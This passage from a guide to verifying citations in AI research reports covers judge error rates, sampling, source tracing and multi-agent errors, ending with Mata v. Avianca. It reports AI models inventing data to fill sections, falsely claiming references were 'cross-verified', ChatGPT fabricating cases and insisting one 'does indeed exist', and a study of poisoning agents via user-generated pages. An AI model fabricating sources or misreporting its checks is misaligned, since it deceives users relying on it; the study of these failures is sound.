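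A pass from the judge is less reliable when more of the report's citations are bad. If only 30 of the 100 citations were good, the same judge would pass 22 good ones and 10 bad ones, so nearly a third of the citations it passed would be bad. If 90 were good, it would pass 66 good ones and one or two bad ones, but it would also fail 24 good ones in order to catch nine bad ones.

The result also depends on the judge. Do Rosario and Atef tested Jev, a decision model, on the same claims. Its balanced accuracy was almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's (73.3% against 73.8%) at less than a hundredth of the price, but it passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims. In the example, Jev would pass 49 good citations and nine bad ones. Do Rosario and Atef also tried using Jev for the claims it was confident about and GPT-6 Astra for the rest. This cost about a third as much as using GPT-6 Astra for everything,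 but it passed 19.2% of unsupported claims.

The calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the client's report as in the published test, which may be badly wrong. Goo and colleagues adjusted a small checker to catch 90% of the bad citations in a test set where those citations pointed to a different passage of the right paper, an easy error to catch. At the same setting, the checker caught only 37% in another set, where people had labelled passages that were on topic but did not support the claim. The second kind of error is closer to what a deep research tool produces when it cites a relevant page for a claim the page doesn't support. Goo and colleagues recommend adjusting the checker on a small hand-labelled sample of the material it will be used on.

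A second automated judge can help a person find errors among the claims the first judge accepted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system whose automated checker accepted 14,274 claims about heart treatment. Medical experts reviewed 100 of them without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. Of the claims a second judge had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims picked at random. Those percentages match three out of 11 and two out of 89, so the exact ratio is uncertain. All five errors were small distortions of real guidance, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

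### How many citations a person should read

A person who cannot read every citation can read a random sample. If a share *p* of the citations is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no bad ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad citation, *n* must be large enough to make this 5% or less. If 5% of the citations are bad, the person has to read at least 59.

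| Share of citations that are bad | Citations to read | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 5 hours |
| 10% | 29 | about 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 30% | 9 | 45 minutes |

Dividing 3 by the share of bad citations gives a quick approximation: 60 readings for a share of 5%, 30 for 10% and 10 for 30%. The exact numbers are for a very long report. In a short one, each good citation the person reads raises the share of bad ones among the rest, so fewer readings are enough. If six of 113 citations are bad, 44 readings give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

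The sample has to be random, not the first 29 citations in the report, because an introduction may cite well-known facts while the problems are in a technical chapter. The person checking can number the citations and let a computer pick, but it is better to number the claims that need a source, because a sample of citations can't include a claim that has none.

Audits of real reports found that even the best tools' citations failed about a fifth of the time. At that rate, a sample of 14 citations would include a bad one 95% of the time, so rejecting a report for one bad citation would mean rejecting nearly every report from these tools. A client who wants to accept or reject reports based on a sample has to decide beforehand how many failures to tolerate and what the writer must do about the citations nobody checked.

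A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the share of bad citations. If a person reads 30 citations and finds nine bad, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%. If they read 59 and find none bad, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% are bad, but a report with 113 citations could still contain five bad ones.

The numbers also hold only if the person recognises a bad citation on reading it. Huang and colleagues asked PhD students to check claims from AI reports in their own specialties, and mixed in claims whose answers were already known. The students got 60.8% of those right. Four in five of the known claims contained planted errors, so the students must have missed between about a quarter and a half of the errors. Their task was harder than a support check, because they had to compare each claim with the wider literature. But a reader who recognises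 only three in four bad citations would have to read 79 citations instead of 59 for the same 95% chance of catching at least one when 5% are bad.

A writer can also make a sample less effective by adding claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies a reader who checks a few claims at random and accepts the report if all of them are supported. If a report has ten claims, one of them false, a reader who checks five has a 50% chance of finding the false one. If the writer adds 70 true claims, the chance drops to about 6%, although the false claim may matter just as much. The share of false claims also falls, from 10% to just over 1%, so a score based on that share would improve.

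### Reading the claims that carry the conclusion

Random sampling is as likely to check a citation that supports a passing remark as one that the report's recommendations depend on. Suppose a report with 113 citations bases its main recommendation on three of them, and a person reads 29 at random. The sample has a 41% chance of including none of the three and less than a 2% chance of including them all. The client would be much better off if the person read those three first. In the Deloitte report, for example, the invented Amato quotation mattered far more than a misspelt reference would have.

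Huang and colleagues chose 40 claims per report for their experts. They rated each claim from 1 to 5 for how central it was to the report's argument and took most of the 40 from the top levels, for example 40% from level 5 and 35% from level 4. Within each level, they favoured claims that an automated checker had flagged. A client can use the same method without software by reading the conclusions and tracing each one back to the citations beneath it. This kind of sample can't be used to reliably estimate the share of bad citations in the whole report, because it deliberately over-represents certain claims. A client who also wants that figure needs a separate random sample.

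For these few claims, the person should read the cited source and not rely on a judge's verdict. A judge can still help by pointing to the relevant passage and giving its reasons. In Huang and colleagues' study, PhD students first labelled the claims alone, then reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of three successively stronger AI checkers. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%, though seeing the same claims several times may account for part of the improvement. The researchers also told the students that both the AI's verdicts and the students' own contained errors, and a client could give the same warning to anyone doing this work.

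Reading the source in full can also turn up problems that a support check does not look for. For example, Huang and colleagues re-examined the claim that ADHD medications do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supplied with the claim supports it, so a judge comparing the two would pass it. But newer studies that followed patients for longer report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. If a report's advice depended on that claim, the client would need to know about the newer studies.

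## Checking that the source is the right kind

A citation can lead to a real page that contains the claim and still be poor evidence for it. In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from building several language models. Their highest figure, about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, was for an automated search through many possible model designs, and they compared it with the lifetime emissions of five cars. They also reported a training run that emitted about 12 kilograms. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, describes how journalists presented the highest figure as the emissions from training AI models in general. If a report claims that training an AI model emits as much as five cars and cites one of those news stories, the citation passes a support check, although the original paper doesn't support the claim.

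A news story can also be a lightly edited press release, which puts a company's description of its own product under a newspaper's name. Or a report may cite five pages for one claim when all five copied it from the same place. Checks of whether a cited page supports a claim miss both problems because they look no further than that page. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) notes that FACT, a common citation score, measures whether pages support statements and does not establish a source's authority. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that follows a claim through to checking how reliable its source is.

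### Primary and secondary sources

A primary source comes from the people who ran the study, made the decision, collected the numbers or spoke the words. Which document is primary depends on the field and the exact claim.

| Claim about | Primary source | Secondary source | When the secondary source is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientific finding | The paper reporting the study | A review article, textbook or news story | The claim is about what studies find overall |
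| A court's decision | The judgment or orders | A commentary or a parliamentary report | The claim is about how lawyers read the decision |
| A statistic | The collecting agency's table and notes on method | A news story or a consultant's report | An analyst has adjusted figures from several countries so that they can be compared |

The same document can be primary for one claim and secondary for another. Baethge and Jergas's review of quotation errors is the primary source for its combined error rate, but a secondary source for the rate in any one of the studies it combined. A press release is a primary source for what a company announced, but a claim that the product works needs the test results as its source.

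A client shouldn't simply ban secondary sources. In medicine, for example, a single trial can be an outlier, so a systematic review or clinical guideline is usually better support for treatment advice. *Utility of large language models as information tools for nursing care* compared the sources that DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4.0 gave for the same questions about gout. Clinical guidelines made up 8 of DeepSeek's 21 citations and 11 of ChatGPT's 23, while original research made up 4 and 6. These samples are tiny, but the balance seems right for nurses who need to know what to do, and a rule that allowed only original research would have removed the most useful sources.

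### What the tools cite

Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025), in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, had Google's and OpenAI's deep research tools write surveys of language technology research for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. Both tools relied mostly on existing surveys and summaries instead of the original papers, and both cited social media pages, including Facebook and Reddit. Relying on older surveys is a serious fault in a literature survey, because the new survey inherits their omissions. The evidence is thin, though, because the study covered only three reports per tool, the three authors rated the reports themselves, and they didn't count how many citations were secondary. They also compared the reports with published surveys, one of which Tonja had written.

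Deep research tools differ in how well they follow instructions about which kinds of source to cite. Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, ran one prompt three times on each of the deep research tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt asked for research articles on decomposition, a prompting technique, and excluded reviews and non-research articles. ChatGPT and Claude cited only primary research in all their runs. Gemini's lists of 23 to 44 references each included 5 to 10 blogs, tutorials and similar pages, and 3 to 8 reviews. Nine runs on one subject can't establish a general ranking, and most papers on this subject are free to read online, which makes the ban easier to obey than in a field full of paywalls. The runs do show that a ban in the prompt isn't enough, and that somebody has to check the list.

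User-generated pages, such as Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and YouTube videos, are a larger concern because almost anyone can add to them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions on 11 topics to several tools. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open research agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports. These figures aren't comparable because agents retrieve many pages they never cite. The topics included restaurants and antivirus software, where other people's experience is reasonable evidence, so the share would probably be lower in a policy report. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on a product-comparison topic.

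In larger counts, the mix of sources varies with the subject and the market. *Sources of Truth* (2026) covers 10,959 citations in English answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Government sites and commercial health sites each supplied 22.6%, and academic journals 21.6%. Journals supplied 56.9% of the citations on whether treatments work, while commercial health sites had their largest share, 33.7%, on medication questions. In Chinese-language AI search, news media supplied 28.8% of citations, social media and independent creators 16.4%, and government sites only 4.5%, according to *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026).

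Counts like these sort pages by who runs the website, which is only a rough guide to whether a source is primary. A government fact sheet about a drug trial counts as a government source, but it is a secondary source for the trial. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the agents it covers tended to cite websites ranked higher on Tranco than the search results as a whole. This is somewhat reassuring, but Tranco ranks websites by popularity, and a popular news site can still be the wrong source for what a court said.

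Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the pages themselves in *SourceBench*. They collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems, including search-equipped models and search tools but no deep research tools. A language model then rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as accuracy, named authorship and the website's reputation. GPT-5 came first overall and on six of the eight qualities. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek models, a simpler model with a good search tool found better sources than a reasoning model with a worse one, so the search tool may matter as much as the model. The researchers tuned their automated rater on only 45 hand-graded pages, and at least one researcher works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

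### Several links, one origin

Agreement among sources means little if they copied one another, though readers tend to trust a claim more when several sources agree. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and many articles' matches were outside it. Of 150 matched pairs they examined, 52 were copies of a news agency's story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were licensed content and 8 reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches, mostly from shared login pages and similar text.

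Rewording hides a copy from this kind of search. The software matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten. A person comparing wording would also miss many of the rewritten versions.

AI answers often cite several copies of the same source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had already passed a check for correctness. In 85 of them (33.2%), the answer cited several links for its main claim, but the links traced back to a single origin, which they call an evidence root. The duplicate links did no harm because the answers were correct, but they would have made a wrong answer look just as well supported. The figure comes from one product, whose answers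 are shorter than a research report.

The way agents choose evidence may make this worse. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six deep research agents on DeepHalluBench, a benchmark they built. They grouped similar passages from the pages each agent retrieved, ranked the groups by relevance to the question, and recorded which groups the agent used. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones, and the gap appeared in all six systems. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents prefer evidence that is often repeated, which they call Homogeneity Bias.

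That conclusion goes further than the numbers support, because a group counted as used if the agent used any one of its passages, which gave large groups more chances. An agent that picked 5% of passages at random, with no preference for repetition, would use about 10% of groups with two passages and 40% of groups with ten. Either way, a story that many sites have copied is more likely to get into the finished report than an original that appears once.

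Zhan and colleagues also found that agents made much less use of passages they retrieved later, even when those passages were more relevant. This Anchor Effect could mean that agents settle too early, or that they already had what they needed. *DeepRewind* (2026) gives some support to the first reading. When the experimenters changed the first evidence that an agent running on GPT-4o received, its work got worse, most when that evidence was contradictory. Early search results are often summaries and news stories, so an agent that settles early may never use the original study, though neither project measured this directly. DeepHalluBench's 100 queries were also chosen to provoke errors, and 25 of them have no answer, so its rates don't describe ordinary reports.

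Language models acting as judges can also be misled by copies. Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after seeing one news report, and 90% after seeing three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three, a difference that could be due to chance. When the prompt stated that the three reports were reprints of one news agency story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, while phi4 still accepted 82%. A strong judge may therefore use information about a report's origin when given it, but the experiment did not test whether a judge could find the origin itself.

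Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows why readers can't tell from the reports alone whether identical reports come from one source or several independent ones, even though the right degree of confidence differs between the two cases. In his experiments, language models wrote reports from synthetic documents, and a simple estimate counted every report as new evidence. With one report, the estimate's stated range contained the true answer 94% of the time. With 32 reports from the same evidence, it did so only 26% of the time, because the range had narrowed without any new evidence.

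### Tracing a claim to its origin

To find out where a claim comes from, somebody has to follow it back one link at a time:

1. Write down the claim exactly, including its number, unit, date and scope, and any words such as "about" or "may".
2. On the cited page, look for where the writer got it. There may be a link, a footnote, a news agency's credit or a phrase such as "according to". Open that source.
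3. Repeat until you reach the people who measured, decided or said the thing.
4. At each step, note what changed.
5. Do the same for every other citation attached to the claim, and count the separate origins.

If tracing a claim back leads to a page that gives no source, the report should attribute the claim to that page. Tracing two citations can also lead to different documents that share an origin, such as two stories from one press conference. Finding the same quotation or unusual number in both is a good hint of a shared origin.

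The claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search makes a good example. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles published by April 2025 and found that 53 repeated this ratio or the figure behind it, 3 watt-hours per request. Their account gives the following chain, from the oldest link to the newest:

| Who | What they said | What changed |
|---|---|---|
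| Google, 2009 | An average search uses 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 watt-hours | |
| John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, to Reuters, 2023 | An exchange with a large language model "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search" | |
| A published estimate, October 2023 | About 3 watt-hours per exchange | Cost became energy, and a 2009 figure stood in for a modern search |
| News articles, to April 2025 | A ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times a Google search | All language models became ChatGPT, and "likely" disappeared |

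The 3 watt-hours came from multiplying Google's 0.3 by Hennessy's ten, so comparing the two energy figures only reproduces Hennessy's ratio. If a report cited a newspaper, an industry study and the October 2023 estimate for "ten times", all three links would trace back to one remark by someone with no connection to OpenAI. Google's own figure also has little support. In a follow-up post, *Energy and the Internet* (2009), the company gave it as about 1 kilojoule, or 0.28 watt-hours, and explained only that its engineers had "crunched the numbers".

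Later estimates are much lower. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) lists estimates of about 0.3 watt-hours per ChatGPT prompt from the research group Epoch AI and 0.34 from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who is a primary source but has a stake in the answer. It also lists a calculator that gives 1.83 to 6.95 watt-hours for a short prompt, so estimates still vary widely. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) puts a short GPT-4o query at 0.42 watt-hours, 40% more than a Google search at 0.30. That search figure matches the one from 2009, so even the newer ratio may depend on a sixteen-year-old measurement. A careful report would give the recent estimates with their sources and leave out the comparison with search.

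A claim can be weak even when the citation leads to its original source. Luccioni and colleagues traced the widely repeated claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group, which introduced it with the words "Research shows". The consultants gave no calculation, saying only that the estimate drew on their experience with clients. A research report can cite that document for what the consultants estimated, but not as evidence that AI can cut emissions by that much.

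## Where citations go wrong while a report is being written

A reader who finds a bad citation in a finished report usually can't tell how it got there, but developers can if they record what each part of the system received and wrote. Many deep research tools consist of several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and task. One searches, another takes notes and a third writes the report. The text gets shorter at each handover, and a claim can lose its citation or change its meaning.

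### One claim from search to report

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, analyzed three open-source systems: MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q. One AI-Q report stated that the US Space Force planned to add tracking data on objects near the Moon to shared databases. It cited three real pages, but none of them contains that claim.

The claim first appeared in a search summary. AI-Q uses a search service that returns excerpts from the top three pages and a short summary of all three. The pages covered a new Space Force office for operations between the Earth and the Moon, and a test for a tracking system called Oracle-M. The summary also included the claim that the office would share its data with NASA and others and feed it into joint databases, which none of the pages mentioned. The researcher, the agent that takes notes, accurately repeated this claim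 and attached two of the links. The orchestrator, which assembles the final report, accurately reworded the note and cited three links.

Rewording can also make a fabrication harder to spot. On a question about cloud computing, the researcher made up a procedure, including commands that do not appear in the Google documentation it cited. The orchestrator condensed this into a vague remark about scheduling and kept the link. An engineer might have noticed the false commands, but the final report no longer contained them.

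### Four kinds of error

To find where errors start, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with that agent's own inputs. The method works through four questions and stops at the first failure:

1. Do passages in the input support the whole sentence? If not, the error is a hallucination.
2. Do they still support it after removing the passages that have no citation? If not, the agent relied on uncited input.
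3. Does the sentence have a citation of its own? If not, the error is uncited output. In one example, a note cited Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders, and the orchestrator kept the point but dropped the citation.
4. Does the sentence's citation cover the passages it needs? If not, it has insufficient citations. One note put a $1 billion AI investment by the accounting firm PwC at about 0.5% of annual fee income. It cited a press release that gives the $1 billion, but the percentage came from two other pages.

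A hallucination in this sense can be true, since a model can add a true fact from memory. In one case flagged as a hallucination, the cited page discussed some of the added material, but the orchestrator's inputs did not contain it.

GPT-5 mini made these judgements. To test it, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, with two students on each sentence and a third to settle disagreements. The method chose the same label as the students, out of six, for 76% of the sentences. With so few sentences, the true rate could be from about 63% to 86%. The students did not check the other two systems.

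### Which agents make the errors

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 research tasks and tested up to about 200 sentences or excerpts per agent. The table gives the share with an error:

| What the agent wrote | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
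| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The steps that dealt with one page at a time made the fewest errors. Facts seem to get attached to the wrong source when pages are combined, which may partly explain why citations supported their claims less often as models searched more in Onweller and colleagues' audit. The steps also used different models, which confounds the comparison.

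The researchers then traced back each sentence in the final reports that its citations did not support, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator had made an error, they attributed the problem to it and stopped. Otherwise they checked the agent whose text the orchestrator had used, and so on. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the researcher agent. Hallucinations made up about 31% of all errors and 30% of the orchestrator's errors. The rest of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes.

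The orchestrator gets most of the blame even though the notes contain far more errors, partly because many notes never reach the report. The trace also stops at the last agent to make a mistake, so if the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the final step went wrong, and some of those sentences may already have contained errors.

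The other systems failed differently. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes by code number, which readers can't interpret. Only 28.5% of its claims that needed a source had adequate support, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q. The figure for TrajectoryKit was 7.1%, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often cited a real page for an invented, precise statistic. Even so, its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of report quality, so a client who judged them by how they read would not have noticed the poor sourcing.

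Hirsch and colleagues suspect that model strength explains the difference. AI-Q and MS-Agent write the final report with strong models, which mostly lose citations. TrajectoryKit uses the small open-weights model GPT-OSS-20B throughout, which mostly invents them. This explanation fits the three systems, but nobody has tested it by running one system with several models.

### Inventing content to fill a required section

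Agents also make things up when a task asks for something they cannot get. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) presents FINDER, a set of 100 research tasks that experts made more demanding. For example, a one-line question about why people accept misinformation became a request for a paper of at least 6,000 words with at least 30 peer-reviewed references. Most systems cited less accurately on the FINDER tasks than on the originals.

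The team then used about 1,000 reports to develop DEFT, a list of 14 kinds of failure. The most common was invented material that looks professional, such as methods, data or references. It made up 19% of all failures, which does not mean that 19% of reports contained inventions.

One task asked for a review of 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors, using statistics from publication databases. Perplexity's deep research tool planned 11 chapters, and when it could not access the databases, it kept to the plan and filled the chapters with material it generated itself. Another task asked for an essay on three investors with "authoritative empirical data support". The model Kimi K2 claimed that the family fund of one of them, Duan Yongping, had an audited return of 30.2% a year over two decades. Duan is a private investor whose detailed results are generally not public, so the OPPO team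 concluded that the model had probably made up the figure.

A third task required original research on AI in psychological counselling and excluded reviews. Several of the report's 24 references had links that were dead or led to entries that do not exist in PubMed Central, and some of the real papers were reviews or commentaries. The model also wrote that "all references have been cross-verified and meet the specified requirements." A client who asks for verified references may get a sentence like this even if the model has not checked them.

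The 19% is a rough figure because five language models did most of the sorting and experts checked only samples. In one sample analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled a report's claim that two software plug-ins had closed in July 2025 as "entirely false future events". The study came out that December, so the dates had probably already passed and the model's information was out of date. Some of the material classed as invented may therefore be real.

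### Citing pages the model has not opened

A search engine returns a short snippet from each page, and an agent can answer from these snippets without opening any of the pages. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested this in *Retrieved but Not Read* with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. They gave seven model set-ups the same ten search results for each fact. Depending on the model, between 2.6% and 76% of answers were given without opening a page. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of its three GPT-5.6 models, did this 54% of the time when it used its own web search.

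Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's site. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. The article was accurate when PayPal published it, so a check of whether the source supports the claim would probably pass this citation.

Answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened the page it cited. The cited page contradicted the answer in 6.4% of cases with snippets alone and 2.3% with an opened page. Part of the gap may come from differences between models, since the weakest one also opened the fewest pages. A smaller experiment gives better evidence that reading the page helps. On 50 claims about sport, Google's Gemma 4 accepted the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page in the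 results, and it opened no page in any of those cases. It accepted none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16.

These were short questions, but the same thing can happen in long reports. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe a report on whether a small airport can benefit its region. The agent had failed to open many of the sources it cited, yet it attributed exact figures to them, such as 18,377 jobs for one airport. The figures may have come from search snippets or the model's memory, and some may be right, but the report did not disclose that the agent had not read the pages.

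A model can open a page and cite it without using it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish a correct citation, where the source supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model also used the source to produce the claim. If a model answers from memory that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and then attaches a document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful.

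To see what triggers a citation, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weights model, simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. Much of the decision to cite depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The activations at the point where the model gave its answer were not among the most important. Amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% produced over 90% of the missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

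This suggests that the process that leads a model to cite can be partly separate from the one that produces its answer. If the same is true of larger models, it would help explain why so many cited pages are on topic but don't support the claim, because a page can match the names in a sentence without containing the fact. Van Dort and Heuss studied only one small model, mostly with a single document, and did not map how it produces its answers, so they could not tell how far the two processes overlap.

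### Remedies and what they leave

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. The first added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations. The second replaced the researcher's notes with raw excerpts from the pages the notes cited, because excerpts had been the most reliable text in the system.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
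|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Bar on uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| Raw excerpts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

Each change raised recall by about five points without lowering report quality. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so some of the gain could be chance, though both changes helped and the tasks were the same each time.

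The instruction barring uncited information mainly reduced sentences with no citation, which fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%. But citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60% of errors, so the combined share of the other two kinds, reliance on uncited input and insufficient citations, must have grown from about 22% to 47%. The total number of errors also fell, but not by enough to explain this growth. The model seems to have replaced some missing citations with inadequate ones. The instruction also doesn't address false claims that come with a citation, as the Space Force claim did.

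Passing raw excerpts to the orchestrator would probably have prevented the Space Force claim, because the orchestrator would never have received the invented summary or the note. But the orchestrator could still invent claims itself, and an excerpt can omit a qualification found elsewhere on the page. Neither change improves the choice of sources.

Another remedy is to let the model cite only pages or papers that the system actually retrieved, which ordinary software records in a registry. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a system that writes research papers, a script saves 8 to 15 references from the database Semantic Scholar, and the system rejects any citation that doesn't match one of them. This should prevent invented references, but a match shows only that the paper exists. After the first draft, the system also looks for passages with too few citations and searches for papers to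 add. Some claims are therefore written before the system finds their sources, which makes it easier to attach a paper that is on the same topic but doesn't support the claim.

Sadeghi and Khajavi, in *Lab Notes*, measured the effect of a registry at the research organisation FirstPrinciples by comparing two versions of a tool that writes physics reports. The model wrote the reference list in the first version, and software generated it in the second. Across 46 reports, faulty references fell from 12 of 725 to 2 of 907, and wholly invented ones fell from two to none. The number of claims that their sources contradicted rose from 65 to 86, but the second version had more citations to check, and the rate stayed at about 2%. A larger share of the second version's claims had support, but the registry may not be the reason, since Sadeghi and Khajavi also report better retrieval in that version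 and ran each version only once.

When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, it had a registry of verified links, but over 40% of the claims that needed a source still lacked adequate support. A link checker can't ensure that claims are adequately supported either.

Developers can also forbid agents to cite pages they haven't opened. The instructions in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, ban citing search results, failed visits and invented source identifiers. An agent that obeyed this ban would not have cited the unopened sources in the airport report. It could still misread a page it had opened, and the paper does not measure the ban's effect separately.

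Allowing an agent to cite only sources it can open can also push it towards worse ones, because it can't open many of the best. If it can't open an original study, it may cite a news story about it instead. Al Kalbani and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code search for the 102 weather articles in their test. Without a library login, Codex found 42 and Claude Code 15. With one, they found 82 and 79. Publishers' sites sometimes blocked the tools even when the articles were free to read.

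## False citations in court filings and the rules that followed

Courts have built up the best record of well-formed false citations because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up the cases in a filing. Finding a cited case that doesn't exist helps their side. The judge may search too, and then describes the result in a public decision. Few readers of a research report have a reason to look up its references.

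A US case citation works like a library shelfmark. It gives the parties' names, then a volume, a reporter (a published series of court decisions) and a page, and finally the court and the year. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) should be a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. To invent a citation like this, a writer needs only two plausible names and two numbers of the right size. ChatGPT invented this one. Judge Kevin Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), traced each part of it:

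| Part | In the invented citation | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Varghese v. China Southern Airlines | The Eleventh Circuit has had no party called Varghese since its electronic records began in 2010 |
| Volume, reporter, page | 925 F.3d 1339 | *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different appeals court |
| Docket number, on the copy filed later | 18-13694 | *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |

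The citation for another invented case in the same lawsuit, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, gave the volume, page, court and year of a real decision, *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, and only the names were wrong. A reader who looked up the volume and page and saw a 2012 decision from the right court could easily have missed the error.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

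He first told ChatGPT to argue the point, and it agreed with him but cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT invented cases. Naboulsi later found that other models also fabricated far more often when the prompt asked for citations.

Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief on 1 March 2023, declaring under penalty of perjury that its contents were true. LoDuca had read the brief for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

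In their reply of 15 March, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find and said the few real cases cited did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Castel ran his own search, failed to find several of the cases, and ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine.

LoDuca gained an extra week by falsely claiming to be on vacation. On 25 April he filed copies or excerpts of eight decisions, six of which ChatGPT had invented. He said he could not find the ninth, but did not explain why his brief had cited it. The text of *Varghese* starts as a wrongful-death claim, then describes a passenger denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The fake decision also cites other cases, some of them invented and others real but missing the words it quotes.

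Schwartz had already searched for *Varghese* himself and found nothing. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial case databases. He first told the court that such answers had misled him, but later said they had confirmed his suspicions. He did not admit the fabrication until 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's reply.

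Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a combined $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to the six judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He based the finding of bad faith largely on what they did after the warning, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or his orders.

Checking whether the cited cases existed would have caught the invented ones before filing, and Schwartz had in effect done this and ignored the result. The brief would still have been bad without the invented cases, because Castel found only one real decision in it that supported the point it was cited for and another that did so in part.

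### What Charlotin's database counts

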